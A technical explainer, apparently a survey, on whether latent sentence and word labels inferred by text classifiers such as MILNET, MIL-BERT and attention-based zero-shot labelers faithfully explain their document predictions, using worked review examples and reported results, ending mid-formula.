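# Latent Local Labels as Explanations of Text Classifiers, and Whether They Are Faithful

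## Local labels, document predictions and the meaning of faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, or favourable or unfavourable. Developers train it on texts labelled with the right answer, which nearly always concerns the text as a whole. Some classifiers also assign a class or a score to each sentence, word or phrase, although their training data had no labels for these parts, and their developers offer these results as the explanation for the class of the whole text. For instance, *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) presents a classifier that displays a topic and a sentiment for every sentence of a film review after training on whole-review labels alone, and reports that its explanations are more faithful than word-level ones. Such claims are rather hard to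 check, and a text of four sentences is enough to show most of the difficulty.

### A two-star review

Here is an invented restaurant review, which its writer rated two stars out of five:

> The dumplings were superb. But we waited an hour for a table. Our waiter was new. The bill was wrong.

The two stars are the *document label*, the class of the whole text. A *local label* is a class or score for one part of the text, here a sentence. The owner can tell from the stars that something went wrong, but not that the trouble was with the bookings and the till rather than the kitchen. *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (Angelidis and Lapata, 2017) opens with a similar case, a two-star review by someone who liked the burger, fries and milkshake but spent half an hour in the drive-thru.

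A neural classifier first turns each sentence into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers (300 in Angelidis and Lapata's system) that represents the sentence in all later computation. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers. Training adjusts the whole model until its predicted ratings are close to the real ones. Another component can then compute a score from each embedding, say from −1 for a complaint to +1 for praise. These scores are *latent*, meaning that the model infers them and the training data don't contain them. An *aggregation function*, such as a plain average in the simplest case, combines the scores into a prediction for the document.

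Suppose a classifier produces the scores below and files a review as unfavourable whenever the result falls under zero.

| Sentence | Inferred score | What the writer meant |
|---|---|---|
| The dumplings were superb. | +0.9 | praise |
| But we waited an hour for a table. | −0.8 | complaint |
| Our waiter was new. | −0.3 | an excuse for the staff, so neither |
| The bill was wrong. | −0.6 | complaint |

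The average is −0.2, hence unfavourable, which fits the two stars.

Researchers infer sentence labels mostly because paying people to write them is expensive. Ratings come free with the reviews, so Angelidis and Lapata had 335,018 rated Yelp reviews to work with. To test their sentence labels, they had to pay three annotators per review, which they did for 100 Yelp reviews (1,065 sentences). *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent price of about £0.41 for three crowdworkers to annotate one restaurant-review sentence. At that rate, labelling the roughly three million sentences in the Yelp collection would cost about £1.2 million.

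The argument from cost is weaker than it used to be. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that a label from a self-hosted language model costs at most a quarter of a US cent, so labeling the same three million sentences would cost about $7,500. The labels are also decent. When the task was to name what a sentence evaluates and how, their best fine-tuned model scored 84.9 out of 100 after training on machine labels and 86.4 after training on an expert's. When the annotator also had to mark the exact phrase, the gap widened, with scores of 66.2 and 71.5. In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern. Language models were reliable on single phrases but less reliable on how the phrases connect, and the paper still treats human annotation as the standard.

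But a label from a crowdworker or a language model describes the sentence, and is not evidence of what happened inside a classifier that never received the label. Bought labels are enough for an owner who wants to know what to fix, but finding out why the classifier marked this review as unfavourable requires looking at the classifier.

### Correct, plausible, causal

People tend to confuse three questions about local labels: whether they are correct, whether people find them convincing, and whether they caused the prediction. For the four scores in the table, each question can have a different answer.

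Three of the four scores match what the writer meant, but the score for the waiter does not. If the owner sees the scores next to the verdict, they may well accept all four, because a new waiter fits so naturally with an hour's wait and a botched bill. An explanation is *plausible* when people find it convincing, whether or not it is true, and this one is plausible throughout.

In this example, the verdict comes from a separate component, not shown on the screen, that processes the whole text and has learned in training to associate the word "bill" with low ratings. The four scores are only displayed, so changing them all to +1 would leave the review classified as unfavourable. The labels are therefore mostly correct and wholly plausible, but they have no effect on the verdict. This matters little to the owner but more to the developer, who may discover the problem only when a happy customer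 writes "They tore up the bill because it was my birthday" and the classifier marks the review as a complaint.

Users would get little warning of this in daily use. *Agreement* is how often the combined local labels match the final prediction. It might be very high in this classifier, since diners who mention the bill are usually complaining and the sentence scores also reflect the complaint. This agreement is a correlation between two quantities that both depend on the same text, and it measures how reliably a user could guess one from the other.

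A wrong local label can also be faithful. If the classifier does average its sentence scores, the mistaken −0.3 for the waiter is part of the reason for its prediction. An explanation that includes this score describes the classifier accurately and shows a developer a mistake they would want to see.

### What Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithful

Much later work starts from an opinion piece on this point, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). It uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Reasoning process" is vague, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a tighter definition: a faithful method accurately describes causal information about the decision. By this definition,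 an explanation that uses local labels is *faithful* when it correctly describes what produced the prediction.

In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, presumably because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add an example involving a legal requirement. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons, and if a model made the decision, the stated reasons have to be the model's.

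Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use human ratings, because raters who understood the model would not need an explanation. They would also exclude human-made correct labels, because these reward a classifier for reasoning as people think it should. Nor do they accept an explanation's usefulness as proof that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The ban on human judges seems right for the networks that companies deploy, but it is perhaps a little too strict for networks small enough for people to check by hand.

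Experimental evidence also shows that these qualities do not always occur together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on training methods that steer a model away from planted shortcuts and towards the intended evidence. One method made models more robust against the shortcuts but made the explanations less accurate about the models. The study concludes that researchers cannot infer an explanation's accuracy from the model's robustness or from how sensible the explanation looks.

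Jacovi and Goldberg's other main claim is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out and will not match the computation on some inputs. Every method therefore eventually fails an all-or-nothing standard, and another counterexample adds little. They would prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task (it might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering), or for a particular region of inputs, down to a single text. They did not provide a scale for measuring this, but left it to the field as an open challenge.

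The meaning of faithfulness is still an open question. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three existing measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the term is too vague until someone specifies which claim about the model an explanation expresses. With local labels, the claim is at least fairly definite. It is that particular scores, combined in a particular way, produced the verdict.

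### Three wirings

How far that claim can be true depends on how information gets from the text to the prediction. Most designs use one of three arrangements, and all three could display the table's four scores beside the same unfavourable prediction.

In a strict chain, the text determines the local labels and the labels alone determine the prediction, so changing the text cannot change the prediction if the labels stay the same. If someone changes the score for the hour's wait from −0.8 to +0.8, the average moves from −0.2 to +0.2 and the prediction becomes favourable, as a reader would expect from the display.

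However, the guarantee covers only the last step. It does not ensure that the labels are correct, as the waiter example shows, or that they are local. If the component that scores the sentence about the dumplings takes the whole review as input, that score may depend on what the review says about the bill. In the extreme case, this component could determine the verdict itself and encode it in the four scores using an arbitrary code. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same problem in systems where one component selects words and another predicts from those words only. The selector can determine the class and signal it by selecting words from the beginning or the end of the text, so that their meaning hardly matters. Researchers call it leakage when a value carries useful information beyond what its name covers. This risk is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a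 claim that still needs testing.

The next arrangement keeps the chain and adds a *side path*, a route by which the text affects the prediction without passing through the local labels. A handful of scores discards most of what a text contains, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that confining the predictor to such scores can reduce accuracy considerably. Adding a side path guarantees only that the labels can still influence the prediction, not how much they do. If the side path subtracts 0.5 from the average, the total for the review is −0.7, and the same correction to the hour's wait raises it only to −0.3, which is still unfavourable. On another review the side path might contribute almost nothing, and the labels would then determine the prediction. The explanation is therefore more faithful for some texts than for others, which is the kind of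 gradation that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, tested on images whether a classifier uses its side path only where the labels fall short. In one task the model had to add two handwritten digits, so the digits were all it needed. They compared each model's normal predictions with those it made when the side path no longer depended on the input. Models trained for accuracy alone still relied on the side path. When the training penalised that reliance, the more flexible models stopped relying on it and stayed accurate. The inputs were images rather than reviews, but nothing in ordinary training for accuracy would discourage a text classifier from relying on its side path in the same way.

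In a separate readout, the model predicts the document's label directly from the text, and another computation produces the local labels. Angelidis and Lapata needed one for HIERNET, a comparison system that averages sentence embeddings into one document embedding and has no sentence labels of its own. They gave every sentence the score of the whole document, and in one variant multiplied it by the sentence's weight in the average. The weights add up to one, so the weighted scores always sum to the document's score, but they agree perfectly only because they were computed from that score. In one four-star review, a sentence about disappointing, lukewarm food and a sentence about tasty dishes both received +0.23 before weighting.

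More often the readout is a probe, a small extra classifier trained to recover a label from the embeddings. A successful probe shows that the embeddings contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three numbers and holds three intermediate values: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. For 2, 3 and 4, these are 5, 9 and 4. The output depends only on the 9, so it stays the same if the 5 is replaced with 100. Yet a probe recovers the 5 without error, and the 5 looks like a natural step towards the answer because most people would add that way.

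Results for larger models are more mixed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged statements true or false under instructions to deceive. They broke the model's internal state into thousands of features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and by their estimated influence on the answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing a larger set of 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1 percent. The probe therefore picked up some information the model uses and a good deal that it hardly uses.

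A separate readout can be faithful, but someone has to show it by *intervention*, which means setting an internal value by hand and observing the prediction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use as their benchmark an experiment in which the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one relating to California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks take a great deal of human work for each prompt. Much of the field has been looking for a method that takes less.

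## Inferring sentence labels from document labels

One way to reduce that work is to build a classifier that has to compute its prediction from sentence labels. The usual framework is *multiple instance learning*, in which training examples, called instances, come in groups called bags, and only the bags have labels. In text classification, each document is a bag and its sentences are the instances. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives an example outside text classification, from drug research, where a molecule can take many shapes. Chemists can observe whether the molecule has an effect, but not which shape produced it.

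### From one positive sentence to an average

In its original form, the framework assumes that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. Suppose a health inspector wants to find reviews that report food poisoning. A review is positive if even one sentence reports it, whatever the other sentences say. A negative label therefore means that every sentence in the review is negative, while a positive label does not show which sentence is responsible. The matching aggregation function is the maximum, so the document's score is the highest score the classifier gives to any of its sentences.

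Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether neural models follow this rule. They built artificial bags with two clues to the label, one that was easy to learn but broke the rule and one that followed the rule but was slightly harder to detect. At test time they changed the rule-breaking clue in a way that a correct model would ignore. Five prominent models each failed at least one such test. They could learn, for example, to treat a bag as positive unless it contained a negative instance. A simple network that takes the maximum of its instance scores passed the basic test. The failing models combine information from all the instances before a final layer makes the prediction, and nothing prevents that layer from using the absence of an instance as evidence. The inspector's classifier might then flag every review that doesn't mention dessert, and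 sentence labels could not show why, because they apply only to sentences that are in the review.

Star ratings do not follow the rule. If they did, the praise for the dumplings would have made the two-star review favourable. Carbonneau and colleagues use the term "collective assumption" for any rule under which several instances together determine the label. Their example is a traffic jam, which requires many cars. For reviews, the simplest rule of this kind is an average.

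Kotzias, Denil and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Multi-Instance Transfer Learning*, inferred sentence ratings from review ratings in this way, and they refined the method in 2015. They first trained a network to predict review scores and took sentence embeddings from it. They then looked for sentence scores that average out to the right review score and that are similar for similar sentences. A simple cost with these two properties is

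J = Σ sᵢⱼ (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)² + λ Σ (mean score in review k − rating of review k)²

The first sum runs over pairs of sentences from the whole collection, where ŷᵢ is the inferred score of sentence i and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two embeddings. The second sum runs over reviews, and λ sets the balance between the two sums. If "The bill was wrong" and "They got our bill wrong" have a similarity of 0.9, scores of −0.6 and +0.4 add 0.9 to the loss, while scores of −0.6 and −0.5 add only 0.009. An unrelated pair with a similarity of 0.05 adds only 0.05 when its scores differ by 1. The similarity term is useful only if the embeddings place sentences with the same sentiment close together. If "The soup was hot" and "The soup was not hot" have nearly the same embedding, minimizing the loss pushes their scores together.

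An average also gives "We parked outside" as much influence as "We were ill all night". Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2017) therefore learned a weight for each instance. Their model applies a linear regression to the weighted average of the instance vectors. Because the regression is linear, scoring each vector first and then averaging the scores with the same weights would give the same result, so each instance has its own score. Most neural classifiers include a nonlinear step that makes the two orders give different results, so a designer has to choose whether to combine embeddings or labels. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) argues for combining embeddings, on the grounds that a mean is a bad way to combine instance scores but may work well for building a representation of the bag.

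### MILNET, step by step

Angelidis and Lapata chose to combine labels. Their network, MILNET, first splits a document into segments, which are either sentences or clauses.

A *segment encoder* computes an embedding vᵢ from the words of segment i alone. The encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors, each three, four or five words wide, along the segment and keeps each detector's strongest response. There are 100 detectors of each width, so the embedding has 300 numbers.

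A *segment classifier* then computes class probabilities:

pᵢ = softmax(W vᵢ + b)

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one, so for ratings from one to five stars, pᵢ is a list of five probabilities. Training sets the values of W and b, which are the same for every segment of every document.

*Attention weights* determine how much each segment counts. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence item by item and carries a memory along, runs over the segment embeddings in both directions. It produces a vector hᵢ for each segment that also reflects the neighbouring segments. MILNET compares a transformed version of this vector with a learned vector k and normalises the results:

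eᵢ = k · tanh(A hᵢ + c)

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₘ))

The m weights are positive and add up to one. The class probabilities of the document are the *weighted sum* of those of its segments:

P = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ

Finally, the *document loss* is the sum of −log P(y) over all training documents, where P(y) is the predicted probability of a document's true rating. It is small when the true ratings get high probabilities. Training adjusts all the components together to reduce this loss and uses no segment labels.

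For display, MILNET converts a segment's five class probabilities into a polarity between −1 and +1 by summing them with weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A sentence with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 gets a polarity of −0.65. A "gated" version multiplies the polarity by the attention weight, which moves the polarities of unimportant segments towards zero.

HIERNET, the comparison system from the first section, shares MILNET's encoder and kind of attention, but it applies the weights to the vectors hᵢ instead of to class probabilities. Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022) explain in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* that users want to know which instances matter and which class each one supports. Attention weights are never negative and are the same for every class, so at best they show which instances matter, and researchers dispute even that. MILNET's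 segment probabilities also show which class each segment supports.

MILNET is still not quite a strict chain from text to labels to prediction, because the text also affects the prediction through the weights. If one sentence has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the weights can put the document's probability anywhere in between, and the component that sets them has access to every segment. The weights are therefore a side path by the definition used so far. This side path is fairly harmless because a developer can display the weights next to the labels, but the labels alone are an incomplete explanation.

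### One review, many possible labels

Here is an invented review of three sentences, with only two classes, favourable and unfavourable.

| Sentence | Probability of favourable | Attention weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful. | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| The staff were kind. | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| We were ill all night. | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.40, so the review counts as unfavourable. The total would also be 0.40 if all three sentences had a probability of 0.4, whatever the weights, or if the soup and the staff had 0 and the illness had 0.67, which would reverse all three labels. Even with the weights fixed, there is only one equation for three unknown probabilities. The document loss is the same in all these cases, so training on this review does not favour the sensible labels.

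Training can also correct the same error in different ways. Suppose this reviewer was forgiving and did give a favourable rating. The loss falls if the classifier raises the probability that the illness sentence is favourable, which makes that sentence's label less accurate. The loss also falls if attention moves from the illness sentence to the soup sentence, which leaves the label correct. The correction to each sentence's probability is proportional to the sentence's weight, so the illness sentence gets three times the correction of either of the others. A sentence with a weight close to zero gets hardly any correction, so its label can be almost anything without affecting the loss.

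Using one encoder and one classifier for all the documents narrows the choice of sentence labels. Suppose three other reviews each contain two of these sentences, and the aggregation function is an average. The average has to be 0.5 for the soup and the illness, 0.85 for the soup and the staff, and 0.45 for the staff and the illness. Each sentence appears in two of these reviews, so its label has to fit both. Only 0.9 for the soup, 0.8 for the staff and 0.1 for the illness satisfy all three conditions.

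In real collections, however, a rating is a class and doesn't determine an exact average. Few sentences recur word for word, so what the classifier learns from one review carries over to another only through similar embeddings, and learned weights add more unknowns. Some sentences also can't be separated, however many reviews there are, because they nearly always occur together. If new waiters appear mostly in reviews that complain about a long wait, a mildly negative score for "Our waiter was new" hardly hurts the classifier's predictions and may even improve them. That would explain a score like the −0.3 in the two-star review.

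A classifier can label every document correctly and still mislabel sentences. Carbonneau and colleagues draw two decision boundaries that both classify every bag correctly, but only one also classifies every instance correctly. Conversely, under the "any positive instance" rule, a classifier that labels one percent of the instances in every negative bag as positive is 99 percent accurate on those instances but gets all of those bags wrong. In the studies they survey, accuracy on bags is only weakly related to accuracy on instances, and the best method for one is rarely the best for the other. In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon point out that theory had mostly dealt with bags, and they propose a framework for assessing whether a given algorithm can learn instance labels.

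### How well the labels match human ones

To check MILNET's labels, Angelidis and Lapata built a test set called SPOT. Besides the 100 Yelp reviews, it contains 97 IMDB film reviews with 1,029 sentences. Annotators labelled each sentence, and separately each clause, as negative, neutral or positive. The scores below date from 2017 and are now mainly of historical interest. They are macro-averaged F1 scores, which give every class the same weight. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that a system finds with the share of the system's predictions of that class that are correct.

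| System | Yelp sentences | Yelp clauses | IMDB sentences | IMDB clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class for everything | 19.02 | 17.03 | 18.32 | 21.52 |
| HIERNET, document score for every segment | 55.33 | 51.43 | 48.47 | 49.70 |
| HIERNET, gated | 56.64 | 58.75 | 62.12 | 57.38 |
| MILNET, gated | 63.35 | 59.85 | 63.97 | 59.87 |
| Network trained on segment labels | 56.18 | 59.96 | 58.32 | 62.95 |

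MILNET did about as well as a network trained directly on human segment labels, although that network had only one or two thousand labels. At the time this was a strong argument for multiple instance learning.

The gated HIERNET is more interesting for explanation. It scores each segment only by scaling the document's score, so it has no direct way to tell praise from complaint within one review. Yet it comes within 1.1 points of MILNET on Yelp clauses and 1.85 points on IMDB sentences, and neither difference is statistically significant. The gaps of 6.7 points on Yelp sentences and 2.5 points on IMDB clauses are significant.

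HIERNET matches human sentence labels fairly well because most opinions in a favourable review are favourable, and its attention weights identify many of the neutral segments. On Yelp clauses, gating raised HIERNET's F1 for the neutral class from 2.39 to 55.38, compared with 56.60 for the gated MILNET. Since HIERNET has no sentence labels of its own, a good score on SPOT is weak evidence that sentence labels produced a system's prediction.

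A comparison with the averaging method of Kotzias and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On their two-class test sentences, that method was 86.3 percent accurate for Yelp and 86.0 percent for IMDB, while MILNET reached 94.0 and 91.9 percent. When Angelidis and Lapata gave the averaging method MILNET's sentence embeddings, its accuracy rose to 93.2 and 91.0 percent, so most of the improvement came from better embeddings rather than a better way of combining labels.

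MILNET's advantage is clearest when one review contains opposite opinions. In the four-star review, HIERNET gave the clause about lukewarm food a positive score, while MILNET gave it −0.10 and gave "but nothing wowed me" −0.07. When human judges compared clause summaries from the two systems, 61 percent preferred MILNET's for bringing out the positive and negative points, and 28 percent preferred HIERNET's. For summaries made of whole sentences, the figures were 37 and 34 percent. The judges assessed how useful the summaries were, not how faithful.

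### Labels recovered after training

Some designs combine embeddings during training and recover sentence labels afterwards. *Learning and Interpreting Multi-Multi-Instance Learning Networks* (Tibo, Jaeger and Frasconi, 2020) treats a review as a bag of sentences and each sentence as a bag of three-word sequences. Its network has no internal sentence labels; it uses maxima and averages to combine the sequence embeddings into sentence embeddings, and those into a review embedding.

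After training, they sort the internal sentence vectors into a few clusters and use each sentence's cluster as its label. They then train a decision tree to predict the network's output from the share of a document's sentences in each cluster. On IMDB reviews, they got four clusters. The most typical sentences were favourable in one cluster, unfavourable in two, and neutral or ambiguous in the fourth. One rule classifies a review as positive if more than 12.63 percent of its sentences are in the favourable cluster and at most 12.97 percent are in one of the unfavourable ones. The ambiguous cluster contained 41 percent of all sentences and did not appear in the rules for reviews.

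They first tried the method on a problem with a known answer. The instances were images of handwritten digits. An inner bag was positive if it contained a 7 and no 3, and an outer bag was positive if it contained at least one positive inner bag. The network learned only from the labels of the outer bags, and the clusters and trees recovered the rule exactly. The reconstruction matched the network's predictions in 99.16 percent of cases.

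On the film reviews, the rules gave the same answer as the network in 90.40 percent of cases. Tibo and colleagues call this fidelity, but it is what the first section called agreement. The rules disagree with the network on nearly one review in ten, so they cannot be a correct account of what it did in those cases. On the rest, they may be correct, or they may reach the same answer in a different way. Accuracy also fell, from 92.18 percent for the network to 87.49 percent for the rules. A developer who can accept that loss could use the rules as the classifier, and the explanation would then describe the system that makes the predictions.

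### MIL-BERT and its guarantee

*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) goes back to using the maximum. It is built for texts that are too long for ordinary language models, up to almost a million tokens (words or pieces of words). It cuts a text into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, with a new one starting every 64 tokens. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, turns each excerpt into an embedding, and a linear layer uses the embedding to give the excerpt one score per class. In the standard version, the document's score for a class is the highest score that any excerpt gets for it.

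Training such a system would normally require a lot of memory, because adjusting the network requires stored intermediate results for every excerpt. But only the highest-scoring excerpts affect the adjustment, since a small change to any other excerpt does not change the maximum. MIL-BERT therefore processes each text twice. The first pass scores all the excerpts and records which score highest, without storing intermediate results. The second pass processes only those excerpts and stores their intermediate results. The adjustment is the same as if the results for every excerpt had been stored, provided that both passes pick the same highest-scoring excerpts. Memory use depends on the number of these excerpts and not on the length of the text, though computing time still grows with length.

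The explanatory guarantee comes from the same property. The selected excerpts have the highest scores, and the prediction depends only on those scores, so removing every other excerpt from the bag would not change the output. Few neural classifiers offer such a guarantee, and MILNET does not, because all its segments contribute to the prediction.

The guarantee covers which excerpts are selected, but not why a 256-token excerpt, the length of a long paragraph, scored highly. For one excerpt from a left-leaning news source, Cadigan and colleagues used a separate attribution method, which traced much of the score to the words "fossil fuel industry". The guarantee does not cover this result. A full explanation also has to include the best excerpts for the losing classes, because the prediction depends on which class has the highest score. One variant of the system, which they used to estimate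 authors' birth years, passes excerpts through a kind of decision tree. Its selection scores have no direct relation to the classes, so a user would see which excerpts affected the prediction but not which class each one supported.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that the excerpt labels are correct. Cadigan and colleagues trained a model on 817 news sources labelled for political bias. For this task, the model scored each class by averaging the top three excerpts. Its macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 on whole sources but 0.39 on single articles. Random guessing among three equally common classes would give about 0.33. The paper describes the model as generalising accurately to articles, which seems generous. The model's average error on articles was 0.69 steps on the bias scale, compared with 0.27 for a system trained on article labels.

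The drop has several possible causes. An average source in this collection has about 9,200 tokens, or some 140 excerpts, of which at most nine can be winners (three for each class). Training corrects only the winners' scores, so the scores of other excerpts may never have been accurate. The articles are also short, averaging 98 tokens, so they look unlike the excerpts used in training. It is also possible that a few telltale passages are enough to identify a source's leaning and that most articles contain none. The paper's plot of excerpts shows the winners at the edges of each source's group, but this does not help distinguish between these explanations, because excerpts are chosen as winners for their high scores.

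The same method did better at finding passages that call for a trigger warning, such as scenes of violence. It learned from warnings on whole stories and was 70.9 percent accurate on individual passages, close to the 74.7 percent of Mixtral 8x7B, a general-purpose language model. A story needs a warning if any passage in it does, so the maximum is a suitable aggregation function for this task. Political bias in a news source is probably more cumulative. How far local labels can be trusted seems to depend a good deal on whether the aggregation function matches how the document labels came about.

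### When the embedding of a sentence contains the whole document

All of these systems need information from outside the sentence, because people write sentences to be understood in context. Some add it openly. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) classifies texts from people seeking help by the type of distorted thinking they contain, such as all-or-nothing thinking. Language models propose labelled expressions within each text, and the classifier weighs them. The classifier also receives an embedding of the whole text, partly to help when none of the proposed expressions has the right label. This embedding can affect the answer without going through the labels, and it matters most when the displayed labels cannot account for a correct answer.

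More often, sentence scores stop being local because of how the embeddings are computed, which is harder to notice. Modern language models usually process a whole document at once, and the embedding of each word can draw on every other word. If a classifier takes its sentence embeddings from such a model, vᵢ is no longer a function of sentence i alone, so the scores are not local even though the diagram still shows a strict chain.

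This also weakens the argument that many documents narrow down the labels, which assumed that a sentence has the same score wherever it appears, so a label that suited one review had to suit the others. If the score can vary with the surrounding text, the score of the soup sentence in one review and its score in the next are separate unknowns. Suppose the encoder put its prediction for the whole document into every sentence. The four sentences of the two-star review would each have a score of −0.2, which gives the right average under any weights. The document loss would be the same as if the four scores reflected each sentence's own sentiment, though real models need not go this far.

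*LadderMIL* (2025) restates a formal condition for learning instance labels when the prediction for an instance uses values from outside it. Everything those values could contribute must already be among the functions available for the instance by itself. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Roughly, context may help the classifier choose among the labels a sentence could have had anyway, but it must not add a new way of labelling. Tibo and colleagues make the stronger assumption that a sentence's label depends on nothing outside it.

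That assumption can make sentence labels less accurate. "It was the same again this time" is praise in one review and a complaint in another, and an encoder that receives only those words can't distinguish the two. Early and colleagues note that instance predictions are often inaccurate when they ignore interactions between instances. A designer therefore has to give up either some accuracy in the labels or some certainty about where they come from. MILNET uses context to compute the weights but not the labels, while MIL-BERT uses it to compute the labels, but only from within the same excerpt.

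A developer can get a rough idea of how much mixing has taken place by scoring a sentence alone and then inside its document. If a sentence about the dumplings scores +0.9 alone but −0.2 inside the review, the second score describes the review. Changing that score by hand would not reveal the problem, because the prediction would still change as expected.

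## Word labels from attention and passage selection

A classifier that can infer sentence labels from document labels can also infer word labels from sentence labels. Some researchers use attention weights for this, because a sentence classifier computes them anyway and a developer can display them as word scores. Others first cut the text down to a short passage and then classify only that passage.

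### Attention weights as word labels

Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, trained networks to classify whole sentences, for instance by whether a sentence from a biomedical paper expresses uncertainty. They then used the same networks to find the words that express it, such as "may" and "seems". They called this "zero-shot" because the training data had no word labels.

As in MILNET, a recurrent network produces context-dependent vectors, here one vector hᵢ for each word. A further layer turns hᵢ into a raw score eᵢ. The rest is

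ãᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−eᵢ))

aᵢ = ãᵢ / (ã₁ + … + ãₙ)

c = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ

and the final layers compute the prediction for the sentence from c. The word label is ãᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a word counts as positive above 0.5. MILNET's softmax would not work here. It divides a fixed total among the words, so some word gets a high weight even in a sentence that expresses no uncertainty at all.

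The sentence labels alone don't settle what these scores should be. Suppose the five words of "The sauce may contain nuts" have scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.90, 0.15 and 0.05. They add up to 1.20, so "may" has an attention weight of 0.75. If all five scores are half as large, "may" drops to 0.45 and no longer counts as positive, but its weight is still 0.75 and the prediction stays the same. Rei and Søgaard therefore added two terms to the loss:

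L = Σ (y − t)² + γ [ Σ (min ã)² + Σ (max ã − t)² ]

Each sum runs over the training sentences, y is the prediction, t is the true label (0 or 1), and γ is 0.01. The first extra term pushes the lowest word score in every sentence towards 0, since not every word should be positive. The second pushes the highest score towards the sentence's label, which applies the "any positive instance" rule to words. For the sauce sentence, the second term is 0.01 with the original scores and about 0.30 with the halved ones, so training now favours the original scores.

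They tested the word labels on uncertainty, on grammatical errors in learners' essays, and on negative and positive phrases in tweets. The table gives F1 scores for the word labels.

| Method | Uncertainty | Errors | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words in positive sentences | 26.59 | 24.63 | 16.48 | 21.51 |
| Gradients | 16.18 | 21.65 | 16.90 | 27.92 |
| Attention weights | 73.26 | 28.27 | 19.23 | 30.45 |
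| Network trained on word labels | 79.08 | 34.76 | 37.02 | 42.24 |

The gradient method scores a word by how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the word's embedding. Attention does best of the methods without word labels, and on uncertainty it comes close to the network that had them. But much of that lead comes from having a sensible cut-off. Mean average precision, which ignores the cut-off and measures how high the correct words rank, was 87.86 for attention and 81.78 for plain counting on uncertainty.

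A high attention weight also doesn't mean a word belongs to the class. The detectors for positive and for negative sentiment both gave a high weight to "disappointing". This makes sense for the positive detector, because the word is good evidence against a positive label. But a user who takes the weights as word labels would conclude that the model labels "disappointing" as positive.

### Why transformers needed sharper attention

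*Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei, 2021) puts the same attention layer on top of RoBERTa, the pretrained language model that MIL-BERT also uses. On the uncertainty data, the sentence predictions were fine, but the word labels were close to useless.

| Model | Sentence F1 | Word F1 | Word ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rei and Søgaard's recurrent network | 84.16 | 72.42 | 87.82 |
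| RoBERTa with the same attention | 86.25 | 8.45 | 20.04 |
| RoBERTa with sharper attention | 87.20 | 67.28 | 91.18 |

Random scores would get 14.15 on the ranking measure (again mean average precision). In one excerpt of fourteen words and punctuation marks, the second model gave every item a score of 0.99. RoBERTa's layers had already spread information about the sentence over all the positions, so giving one position more weight in the attention layer would have helped the prediction little. Also, because the weights are the scores divided by their total, scoring every word 0.99 has the same effect on the prediction as scoring every word 0.01.

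The remedy was to raise each score to a power before dividing:

aᵢ = ãᵢ^β / (ã₁^β + … + ãₙ^β)

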